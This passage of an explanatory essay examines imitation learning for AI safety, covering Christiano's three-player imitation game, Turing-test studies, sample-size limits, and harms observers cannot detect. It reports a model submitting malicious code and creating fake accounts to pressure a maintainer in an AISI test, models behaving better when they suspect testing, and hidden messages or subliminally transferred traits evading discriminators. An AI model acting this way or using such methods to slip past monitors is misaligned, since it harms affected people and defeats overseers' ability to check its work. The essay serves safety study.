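Adversarial training has a worse problem when the imitator isn't physically or mentally able to do what the person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95 percent of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over in a way that looks nearly the same as when the person does.

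The robot can only succeed slowly, and the person's successes are always fast, so failure is the only outcome they share. The table gives three measures of how much the robot's behavior differs from the person's, depending on how often the robot fails.

| Robot's failure rate | KL divergence from robot to person | JSD | Best distinguisher's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0.693 | 1 |
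| 5% | infinite | 0.658 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0.593 | 0.95 |

The KL divergence averages, over the robot's behavior, the logarithm of how many times more likely that behavior is for the robot than for the person. Any chance of a slow success makes it infinite, because the person never succeeds slowly. It is finite only if the robot always fails, in which case it is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. The JSD falls steadily as the robot fails more often, so it is also lowest when the robot always fails.

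GAIL would train the robot accordingly. Only the robot produces slow successes, so the best discriminator gives them D = 1 and a reward of −ln 1 = 0. Failures always get a positive reward. If the robot fails in 5 percent of trials, D is 0.5 for a failure and the reward is 0.69. Even if it fails every time, D is 1/1.05 and the reward is 0.05, which is still more than it gets for a slow success.

The distinguishing advantage is no better a guide. It is 0.95 for every failure rate of 5 percent or more, so a robot that usually succeeds gets the same score as one that never does. A robot that stacks the blocks every time is the worst imitator by this measure.

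Suppose the same numbers apply at the chemical plant, where the operator closes a valve within three seconds in 95 percent of alarms and freezes in the other 5 percent. An imitator that needs ten seconds to close the valve would learn to freeze every time.

The definition correctly rejects all of these robots at any sensible tolerance, but a training program has to produce some robot, and it produces the one that comes closest to matching the person. Christiano concludes that an imitator that falls short of an exact match isn't guaranteed to avoid actions its user wouldn't take. He adds that we shouldn't even want this guarantee, because the robot should stack slowly, which the person never does.

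Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximizing some measure of success, and a verifier would solve the block problem. If VARL's verifier checked that the tower was standing, failures would get no reward. Slow successes would get very little if the discriminator's input included the time they took, and much more if it didn't. But somebody would have to write a reliable verifier for the task, and Christiano wanted to avoid the dangers of systems that maximize a score.

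### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own fix is to have the person adapt to the machine. In his three-player game, Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI that learns to imitate Hugh, and Eva is the discriminator.

1. Hugh does the task. He must always complete it, but he does it in whatever way looks most like Arthur's work.
2. Arthur attempts the same task. It has no goal except to make Eva mistake its work for Hugh's.
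3. Eva sees both results and guesses which is Hugh's.
4. All three adjust, and they repeat the game until one of them can't improve.

In the blocks example, Eva first learns that only Hugh stacks fast, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds. Arthur can match that speed, and because Hugh's towers stay up, Arthur must now stack the blocks slowly and successfully to fool Eva. Even if Hugh still knocks over 5 percent of his slow towers, Arthur can now match him exactly, which gives Eva an advantage of 0, compared with 0.95 against a robot that always fails.

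The forklift example shows how this could make a system safer as well as more capable. The driver brakes when she sees somebody through the window, while Arthur has only the camera. If Eva can see collisions, Arthur's will distinguish it from the driver. But the driver can change her habits and stop before every blind corner, whether or not anyone is there, and Arthur can copy that from the camera images alone.

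If the game ends with Eva unable to tell the players apart, Arthur must be completing the task, because Hugh always completes it and Eva can recognize a failure. Otherwise, Eva has found a rule that divides the ways of doing the task into those Arthur can't manage and those Hugh can't. Christiano describes the tasks that Arthur can learn as the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which can exclude a task that both can do. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but they have no way of moving in common.

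The claimed safety benefit is that Arthur tries only to win a guessing game, not to achieve any result in the world, and Hugh decides how to get the task done. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Hugh would almost never do something catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will attribute that action to Arthur, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it. The operators can also block any action Eva attributes to Arthur.

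After training, Arthur works mostly alone. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the process pauses after Arthur has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. Hugh, who doesn't see Arthur's choice, studies the situation and chooses his own action, and Eva guesses which of the two is Hugh's. Arthur loses a point if Eva is right and gains one if she is wrong. Because Arthur has already chosen, it can't behave well only in the randomly selected rounds. But if the pauses cover 1 percent of decisions and nothing else raises suspicion, 99 percent of Arthur's rare mistakes will take effect before anyone examines them.

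The proposal also demands a lot of Eva and Hugh. Eva has to tell success from failure, which is difficult for tasks such as giving sound legal advice. Hugh has to understand what Eva reacts to, or he won't know how to change his behavior. With a linear classifier like Abbeel and Ng's, he can read the weights. If they show that collecting a star in a video game marks a player as human, he stops collecting stars. With a large neural network, he would need trial and error, explanations from Eva, or help from other AI systems. Christiano also notes that Eva and Arthur must stay roughly equal in strength, as in other adversarial training, and that the procedure takes a lot of human labor.

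Going beyond the intersection would require further rounds in which Hugh works with AI assistants, and Christiano is unsure how often that would succeed. Hugh's way of working has changed even without assistants. If the accountant stops phoning suppliers because Arthur can't, the firm would need to check whether she still catches as many fraudulent invoices.

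## Turing tests as measurements of indistinguishability

Once the firm has trained an imitator of its accountant, it needs fresh evidence of how good the imitation is. A Turing test can provide some by estimating the advantage of one kind of distinguisher, usually a person without special training who chats by text for a few minutes. The estimate depends on how many trials the experimenters run and whom they recruit.

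### Wrong too often

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent test, which they describe in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI at the same time and after five minutes judged which one was human. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform took part. Some of the AI systems got a short prompt saying only that this was a Turing test. Others got a detailed persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and slang. A replication with 205 new participants allowed fifteen minutes of chat.

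A paired game like this also yields a distinguisher for a single unknown partner. The partner plays alongside a person, and the distinguisher returns "AI" if the interrogator picks the partner as the human. She picks the partner half the time on average if the partner is also a person, and 73 percent of the time if it is GPT-4.5 with the persona, so the advantage is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. For a system that interrogators pick less than half the time, the distinguisher instead returns "AI" when she picks the other player.

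| System | Prompt | Minutes | Picked as the human | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.5 | short | 5 | 36% | 0.14 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 5 | 56% | 0.06 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | short | 5 | 38% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | short | 5 | 21% | 0.29 |
| ELIZA | none | 5 | 23% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | persona | 15 | 59% | 0.09 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 15 | 56% | 0.06 |
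| ELIZA | none | 15 | 17% | 0.33 |

GPT-4.5 with the persona passed Turing's test because interrogators mistook it for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than chance. But reversing their verdicts would make them right 73 percent of the time, so the system was still distinguishable from a person. By this measure, the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to distinguish than the short prompt did, and almost as easy as ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

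An interrogator can reverse her verdicts only if she knows that she tends to be wrong. But both the students and the online participants judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human significantly more often than chance, so anybody who had seen one group's results could have used them to reverse the other group's verdicts. Dolan reports that interrogators tended to judge partners to be human if they made small spelling mistakes, didn't know things and answered informally. GPT-4.5 with the persona matched this description better than the real people did.

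The transfer bound also doesn't depend on the direction of the error. With a tolerance of 0.23, an event that never happens with a person could happen in up to 23 percent of the AI's conversations.

LLaMa's result with the persona is a better example of a pass. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the model, which was judged human 56 percent of the time, as statistically indistinguishable from the people it competed with. But this kind of pass depends on finding no difference, and interrogators who guessed at random would find none either. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule out random guessing. Interrogators rejected ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so they were paying attention, but they may still have been unable to detect a much smaller difference than the one between ELIZA and a person.

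### Finnish judges and old friends

The students in Jones and Bergen's test did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask each other about life on campus. A judge's knowledge may matter even more in a language that AI systems have seen less of. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected judges in Finland to do better than Americans, because models train on relatively little Finnish and everyday Finnish differs a lot from formal Finnish. Their preregistered hypothesis was that the judges would do better than chance.

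Segersven and Henttonen ran 36 games in May 2026, each lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. Each judge put written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and guessed which was the human after every pair of answers and again at the end. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the description of the experiment that the participants had read and had it write its own instructions, instead of inventing a persona for it.

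At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed Segersven and Henttonen's registered criterion, which required only that the judges' accuracy not differ significantly from chance. This is easy to meet with 36 games. The result is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent, and 68 percent corresponds to an advantage of 0.18.

Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 round-by-round verdicts by the judge's reason and scored each group as the share right minus the share wrong. Verdicts based on language, such as slang or a missing comma, scored −0.35, while those based on known features of language models scored 0.29. Reversing only the language-based verdicts would raise the overall score from −0.02 to about 0.20. But this rule comes from the same data, so only new games could show whether it works.

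In all these games, the human used for comparison is whoever happens to be playing. A firm that wants to replace its accountant needs a comparison with that accountant, preferably made by people who know her. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game for this purpose. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players she knows. One is the target, who behaves normally, and the other is an impersonator who tries to pass as the target. The interrogator isn't told which is which. The three discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

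Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The interrogators found the target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such a test to establish trust, because a colleague who steals could also pass as the accountant for ten minutes.

They then built an AI impersonator of the lead author from an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality questionnaire and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system searched the archive for the 50 most relevant passages and gave them to the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for between 2 and 13 years, played without knowing that an AI was involved:

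- When the AI played the author and a friend impersonated him, interrogators picked the AI in 7 of 10 rounds.
- When the author played himself against the AI, interrogators picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. If the friends' true success rate against the AI were 65 percent, as in the second set of rounds, the study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from 50 percent. The study also had only one target, so it can't show whether the same method would work for other people.

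The friends' comments suggest what a better distinguisher could look for. Several noticed that the AI overdid the author's habits, such as by using too many emojis. One pointed out that it said "let's gooooo" too early, when the author usually saves it for the end of a conversation. Others noticed that it lacked his tendency to push back. The rules also excluded the most obvious way to tell the players apart, because they disqualified anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what he had given them for their birthday.

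### Programs as judges

Human judges are often not the best distinguishers on text. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked automated judges to identify the conversation with a person in each of 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The original human interrogators had chosen correctly in 54.6 percent of these pairs, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, chose correctly in 89.4 percent.

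GPTZero also classified the conversations one at a time and got 77.4 percent right. Since half of them involved an AI, its advantage was 2 × 0.774 − 1 = 0.55. DistilBERT, a small language model that Hager and colleagues trained on part of the data, got 78.5 percent of the pairs right. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance, so the difference doesn't lie in a few telltale words.

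The best distinguisher depends on the AI. When GPT-4.5 or LLaMa used the persona, the accuracy of human judges fell from 68.5 to 39.9 percent, and that of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95.8 to 59.0 percent. GPTZero was about as accurate as before, because it detects statistical patterns typical of language models, which the persona did not remove. But it recognized ELIZA in only 59 percent of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. An AI that satisfies the definition would have to fool all of these distinguishers.

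Other work also found that trained classifiers tell AI from humans better than people do. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, from conversation to estimating colors. In an earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), a simple classifier correctly recognized 72 percent of human answers and 83 percent of AI answers, much better than people did. It therefore mislabeled 28 percent of human answers as AI, which gives it an advantage of 0.55 (0.83 − 0.28). Given single sentences from conversations, it did about as well as people who saw whole conversations, or slightly better.

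In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models write replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. At first, a trained classifier could distinguish these replies from real ones with at least 85 percent accuracy. After Pagan and colleagues tried to make the models more human-like, for example by showing them samples of a user's writing, the classifier's accuracy was still 70 to 80 percent. Replies that were harder to detect also tended to be less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. Most of the models were small, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

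Programs are not always better judges than people. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models judging spoken dialogue averaged 45 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for people. Several of the models labeled nearly every dialogue as human, which leaves a judge with almost no advantage.

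One judge that can tell an AI from humans is enough to show that it is distinguishable, but however many judges fail, a better one might succeed. The largest advantage measured so far is therefore a lower limit on the best possible judge's advantage. For the persona version of GPT-4.5, a firm should use the detector's figure rather than the interrogators'.

Messina (2025), in *Dual Turing Test*, proposes rating the judge instead of the machine, by the judge's accuracy against the AI that is best at evading it. A score of 0.70 would mean that no permitted AI can push the judge's accuracy below 70 percent. The AI's answers must reach a minimum quality and be about as good as the person's, so the judge can't rely on clumsy mistakes or on answers that are too good. Messina would then train AI systems to be easy to detect, the reverse of adversarial imitation, because undetectable systems can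 spread disinformation. He reports no experiments. A high score would help people recognize AI, but a firm that wants to trust an imitator needs the opposite guarantee, that no judge does well against one particular AI.

### What a run of passes proves

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains what passing many tests can establish. An interactive proof is a procedure from cryptography in which a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by answering random questions. In Shieber's example, the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, not just the same network with the points renamed.

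1. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random and shuffles the names of its points.
2. She shows the prover the shuffled network and asks which one it came from.
3. If the networks really are different, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue and he can only guess.

A prover whose claim is false passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ. After 50 correct answers, the verifier has little reason to doubt him, though she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

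Shieber uses this as an analogy and doesn't claim that the Turing test is an interactive proof in the mathematical sense. He is answering the philosopher Ned Block, who argued that an unintelligent machine could pass the test by looking up its replies in a gigantic table.

Suppose an AI can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. Shieber shows that the probability that it does so in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. An AI that does this well over so many conversations therefore almost certainly has a general ability to hold a conversation.

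Block's table fails for a different reason, which is its size. The number of possible conversations doubles with every bit of information in them, and Shieber estimates that the observable universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of all conversations of about 670 bits would exceed that. English carries about one bit per character, so 670 bits is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. An imitator that had memorized only some of the accountant's transcripts, like the generators described earlier that replay genuine examples, would run out of replies as soon as an interrogator chose her own questions.

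The proof assumes that the tests are independent random samples from all possible conversations and that the judge recognizes a failure when she sees one. Both assumptions matter a great deal for safety, but nobody samples conversations this way. Shieber points out that a judge who chooses each test in light of the previous ones may need fewer of them, but the proof does not show this.

The conclusion is also weak as a claim about safety. An AI that responds sensibly in more than half of all conversations may still do something terrible in one of every thousand. The ability to pass as human doesn't rule out harmful behavior, since human fraudsters have it too.

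Shieber also notes that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part, because anybody can write a transcript in which the prover gives the right answers. The transcript of a Turing test has a similar weakness, since the judge may have asked only questions that the system was prepared for, which researchers call a cooked demo. The firm should therefore ask its own questions instead of relying on the vendor's transcripts.

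Tests that run at the same time may also provide less evidence than they seem to. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. The judges have a sensible conversation with each other, so neither learns anything about the program.

### The price of a small tolerance

Suppose that a distinguisher returns "AI" about half the time. The average of n such verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 0.7/√n. To measure the advantage to within ε with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs 1.96 × 0.7/√n to be no larger than ε, which takes about 1.9/ε² transcripts from the AI and as many from the person. If each conversation lasts two minutes, the person's share of the work is:

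| Margin of error | Transcripts from each source | Nonstop chatting by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 6 hours |
| 0.01 | 19,000 | 27 days |
| 0.001 | 1.9 million | 7 years |
| 0.000001 | 1.9 trillion | 7 million years |

*Human or Not?* (2023) reports on one of the largest Turing-style experiments so far, an online game in which over 1.5 million users had more than 10 million short conversations in the first month. If half of these were with people and half with a single AI, the margin of error would be about 0.0006. That is small enough to detect a difference in everyday habits, but far too large to detect a difference in rare events, such as an explosion that a careful operator causes once in a billion shifts.

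A firm can't avoid the cost of a large study by running a small one and reporting no significant difference, because smaller studies are more likely to miss a real difference. The results of the Finnish test and the Personal Imitation Game are both compatible with a distinguishing advantage well over 0.1.

When the accountant never causes some outright harm, the tester can just count how often the AI does, which takes fewer trials. If the AI causes the harm with probability p per trial, the probability of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After 10,000 trials without a harm, the tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A rate just below that would still mean almost 300 harms in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a harm,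 and more if one occurred.

These figures are for one distinguisher that the tester chose in advance. If she tries many distinguishers on the same transcripts and reports the best one, some of its success will be luck, so she has to measure its advantage again on new transcripts.

### Moral Turing tests

A test could also focus on the part of human behavior that matters most for safety. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test. According to *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2018), a machine passes if its behavior in a conversation about moral actions is indistinguishable from a human's. Because the conversation is limited to morality, an interrogator can't identify the machine by asking it to do arithmetic.

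Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz reject the moral Turing test. They see an "unbridgeable gulf" between its method, imitation, and its goal, identifying a genuine moral agent. They argue that widening the test from conversation to all moral behavior wouldn't solve this problem.

Estrada replies that this objection matters less to someone who only wants machines to be safe. A mindless automaton can be dangerous or harmless, and a safety engineer can ask which without deciding whether it understands right and wrong. He would still drop the requirement that machines imitate people. In a 1947 lecture, Turing asked for "fair play" for machines and complained that people excuse a mathematician's blunders but not a machine's. Estrada takes this to mean that we should judge a machine by the standards we apply to people doing the same task, whether or not it resembles them. The accountant's replacement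 would then fail for approving a fraud but not for working faster than a person. Estrada accepts that people may want stricter standards for some machines, such as driverless cars.

Fair play removes the penalty for being better than a person, but it doesn't help if the test covers only talk. A clerk who pads invoices can explain why doing so is wrong, so he would pass a moral Turing test with an advantage of zero for every judge.

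AI systems can also take actions they condemn. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

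### Knowing that it is a test

Everything so far assumes that an AI behaves in a test as it would in use. A commenter questioned this by comparing Roko's strong form of the Turing test to a trustworthiness test for bank tellers, which is no use if the teller passes it and then steals. In the commenter's second case, the bank advertises the job both at a local college and on a private forum for brilliant con artists. The con artists behave exactly like the college applicants until they have the keys, so both groups always pass, and passing doesn't change the probability that the new teller is a con artist. If 30 percent of the applicants came from the forum, 30 percent of those who pass will be con artists. To reduce that share, the bank would do better to stop advertising on the forum.

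The forum stands for training methods that can produce a capable system with goals of its own. Roko's reply that the strong form is a criterion and not a test doesn't help the bank decide whom to hire. In practice, he suggests looking for the smallest model that reproduces the person's behavior, on the theory that a model with no spare capacity has no room for a hidden strategy. Like the bank's choice of where to advertise, that argument is about how the system was produced, and no Turing test can confirm it.

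Testers can try to hide the purpose of a test from the AI. In the Personal Imitation Game, the AI's instructions did not mention an interrogator, an impersonator or a way to win. Hiding a test's purpose is harder with stronger models. In its October 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Claude Mythos 5, but also said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or may behave better when they suspect a test, and the attack rate alone can't show how much each contributes.

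Test results could be misleading if an AI can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it causes harm in 1 percent of its real sessions but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, 10,000 trials will produce about 10 harms instead of 100, and the tester will underestimate the rate of harm by a factor of ten. If it recognizes every test, she will see no harms and put the rate below 3 in 10,000, although the real rate is 100 in 10,000. More trials of the same kind would make her more confident in the wrong estimate.

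## Harms that an efficient observer cannot recognise

A tester can count only the harms she recognizes, even if the AI never notices that she is testing it. The transfer bound has the same limit, because it covers an event only if some distinguisher in the class 𝒟 can detect the event from the transcript. For some harms, no distinguisher in 𝒟 can do this, even though the transcript contains everything that determines whether they happened.

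### Two sources that differ completely

A pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string has 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length. Its output is always one of these strings, while a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The probability of this event differs by almost 1 between the two sources, yet no efficient test tells them apart.

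This doesn't contradict the transfer bound, because nobody knows an efficient way to recognize E. The obvious way is to run the generator on every seed and look for a match, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion seeds a second. Trying only a fraction of the seeds gives an advantage of about that fraction. Even if each seed took a single operation, the detector in Roko's essay, which uses 10³⁰ operations, would have an advantage of at most 3 × 10⁻⁹ by this method.

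Anyone who knows the seed can confirm E by running the generator once, so an observer's knowledge matters as much as her computing speed. If the firm uses the generator for its staff raffle, the result is as good as random to everyone without the seed, but an employee who kept a copy of it knows the winner in advance.

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) construct a harmless counterpart for text, a watermark that lets the holder of a secret key recognize what a language model has written. They prove that without the key, no efficient observer can tell the watermarked model from the original, even with repeated queries. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let E now be the event that the key holder's detector recognizes a text. For long, varied texts, E has a probability of almost 1 with the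 watermarked model and almost 0 with the original. A distinguisher that has the key therefore has an advantage of almost 1, while an efficient distinguisher without it has an advantage of almost 0.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, points out that a watermark no efficient program can detect also can't lower the quality of the text by any measure that a program can compute efficiently, because a drop in that measure would reveal the watermark. This guarantee holds only against observers with limited computation, and no watermark can be undetectable to an observer with unlimited computation.

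The watermark also requires the model to have some freedom in what it writes. If a question has only one possible answer, any change to that answer is visible. Christ and colleagues measure this freedom by the number of random bits needed to draw a response, which is −log₂ of the response's probability. The accountant has a 90 percent chance of approving an invoice, 8 percent of querying it and 2 percent of rejecting it, which gives an average of 0.54 bits per decision. English text has roughly one bit per character, so a 500-character email has about as much freedom as 900 of her invoice decisions. A firm that lets its AI only approve, query or reject invoices therefore leaves much less room for differences it can't see than a firm that also lets it write emails or programs.

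### X and only X

A string does no harm by belonging to a list. The AI counterpart is an output that does damage only when somebody uses it, such as a program that the firm runs, a plan that it carries out or a chemical compound that a laboratory makes. Unlike the forklift's transcript, which left out the collisions, this transcript contains the whole program. But an observer can read a program without learning everything it will do, and testing it covers only the inputs she tries. If the program misbehaves on one input in a billion and she tries a million at random, she has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing.

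Yudkowsky calls the underlying difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. In his Rubik's Cube example, X is solving the cube, which engineers can check and reward, and Y is any harmful side effect, such as the secret cellphone signals. No simple test shows that every possible Y is absent. Yudkowsky adds that this favors careless developers, who can start training as soon as they have a test for X. He thinks it very plausible that difficulties like this would together add about two years to a careful team's work.

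Yudkowsky accepts that exact imitation of a person would avoid the problem. How much of this protection survives when the imitation is inexact depends, in his view, on the kind of inexactness:

- **The imitator is the same person, slightly less intelligent.** His example is a copy of Christiano that is five IQ points duller and differs in no other way. If its makers know this for certain, he thinks they have a pretty good guarantee, since a slightly duller Christiano wouldn't hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver either.
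- **The imitator's outputs are close to the person's by some numerical measure.** He expects the guarantee to disappear quickly if something intelligent chooses the small differences.
- **A human judge can't tell the imitator from the person.** This is the Turing test, and he thinks it gives no protection against any Y that a human can't detect.

He adds that, for the same reason, people can't make a superintelligence safe by inspecting its output. Replacing the human judge with every efficient program helps, because programs can detect a lot that people miss, as GPTZero did with chat transcripts. But the guarantee still covers only what those programs can detect.

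Even without a guarantee against it, the harm may be absent. A pseudorandom generator's 256-bit strings have a property that random strings almost never have, that of being possible outputs of the generator, because its designer built it that way. A working transmitter inside a puzzle solver would also need a cause. Christiano replies to Yudkowsky that such things come from specific optimization pressures in training, and that he aims to build imitators without those pressures, whose mistakes would make them less competent but would not be aimed at anything. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to imitate people well enough to be useful would also be able to slip things past its makers. They disagree about what training produces, and transcripts can't settle that if nobody can recognise the harm in them.

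### Numbers that change a model

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) gives a real example of data whose effect appears only when a model is trained on it. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy came to prefer owls. Numbers from a misaligned model, one that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, also made a copy misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they asked could reliably find these traits by reading the data.

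An observer can still find the difference by training a copy of the model on the numbers and asking it about its favorite animal, so the difference is detectable in the cryptographer's sense. But the observer has to use the data as its eventual user will. Numbers from a model based on GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different company, so a tester who used only Qwen2.5 would have concluded that the numbers were harmless.

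In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that subliminal learning also depends on how the model is trained. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights alone and learning a small addition to them, whose size is set by the rank. In a small Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at all. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

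The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. It was then trained on numbers from a model that favoured wolves, with an opening line that called it ChatGPT. After training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers under the same opening line and in 0.9 percent under Qwen's usual one.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on a trait, which makes it less likely to do serious damage by accident. But the instability also makes testing harder, because a test under slightly different conditions can miss an effect that is nearly total. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's output moves the second toward the first, whatever the data. The theorem doesn't give the size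 of the shift, so it is compatible with an effect that is usually negligible. The traits in their experiments were also mostly simple, and Nature Asia reports that the researchers want further work on how models could pick up more complex ones.

### Caught and missed

Taylor's Arbital article on human-imitators contrasts two failures of adversarial imitation. In one, the person always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. The discriminator catches the imitator by checking nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. In the other, the person produces photographs of cat drawings and the imitator produces similar photographs with messages hidden in them. The discriminator doesn't detect the messages, so it gives the imitator the highest score.

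Even a judge who couldn't solve the Sudoku can catch the first failure, but for the photographs, the judge has to establish that something is absent. *Informed oversight* (Taylor, posting as jessicat, 2016) describes a case in between. An agent fills in part of a Sudoku that has many solutions, and it should get credit if its part belongs to one of them. A judge who is cleverer than the agent can solve the puzzle herself, but her solution will probably differ from the agent's and so won't show whether the agent's part was right.

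A comment on the copy in Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that here the agent can justify its answer, for example by filling in the remaining squares, and can easily be given a reason to do so. With the photographs, however, revealing a message would prove that there was one, but there is no short proof that a photograph contains none. Similarly, the seed of the pseudorandom generator proves that a string is a possible output, but nothing comparable proves that a string isn't. The judge therefore has to give every photograph the same score, which either rewards the ones with messages or fails to reward the ones without.

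Christiano concludes from examples like this that there is a huge asymmetry in the attacker's favor. An attacker who wants to change a distribution in an important way has to choose only one change, while somebody trying to detect it has to consider all the changes that could matter. For instance, an embezzler who alters two entries in a ledger of 10,000 has to pick one pair, but an auditor who can spot the fraud only by looking at the right two entries together has about 50 million pairs to consider.

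He also doubts that it matters much for pure imitation, which neither rewards nor penalizes the imitator for a hidden message. The asymmetry becomes more dangerous when developers add another goal, as VARL does with its verifier, because a change that the discriminator can't see may help the AI reach that goal. Even without such a goal, Christiano would prefer training that actively pushes the AI to do only what people want.

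### A stronger observer

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that using a stronger observer isn't enough because, as Christiano points out, some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. In their example, a system meant to write original novels instead plagiarizes one and rewords it. A reader comparing the two books would notice at once, but she first has to find the original. If each comparison takes an hour, checking a library of a million novels would take about 114 years of nonstop reading. A computer could make this search practical, so a stronger observer does help in this case.

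Extra computing power helps far less against encryption. When a participant in an online discussion suggested giving the discriminator much more computing power than the imitator, another replied that "much more" would have to mean exponentially more. Adding ten bits to the key is enough to cancel a thousandfold increase in the discriminator's computing power. The first participant still thought a secret message very unlikely in practice, because the AI would have to produce large files and know that someone meant to decode them. He also suggested showing the AI's output only to a small group of people.

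An overseer can sometimes remove a hidden signal without detecting it. Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any undetectable watermark can be removed. Similarly, having another system reword every email could destroy many hidden messages. But rewording is meant to keep the meaning, so it doesn't help if the harm is in the meaning. For example, a business plan with a disastrous side effect would still have it after being reworded.

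A stronger observer would catch more harms if they are like plagiarism, which takes a lot of work to detect, than if they are like a cipher, which is infeasible to break. Nobody has shown which one a harmful plan or program from a capable AI would resemble.

### An observer who can see inside

The judge could also look at how the AI arrived at its output, as Taylor suggested in her defense of imitation learning. If the AI comes up with a harmful plan, a judge that is at least as capable and can read the AI's internal states should be able to notice the plan, since noticing it is no harder than inventing it.

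Christiano calls the general task informed oversight, and *Informed oversight* states it more formally. An agent A chooses an output y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). B wants A to maximize some true value U(y). This works if B(y) estimates U(y) at least as well as A could. B's estimate may be worse even if B is cleverer than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that B has not had. If B could read A's thoughts, it would have all of A's information, but to read them B has to understand how A's mind works.

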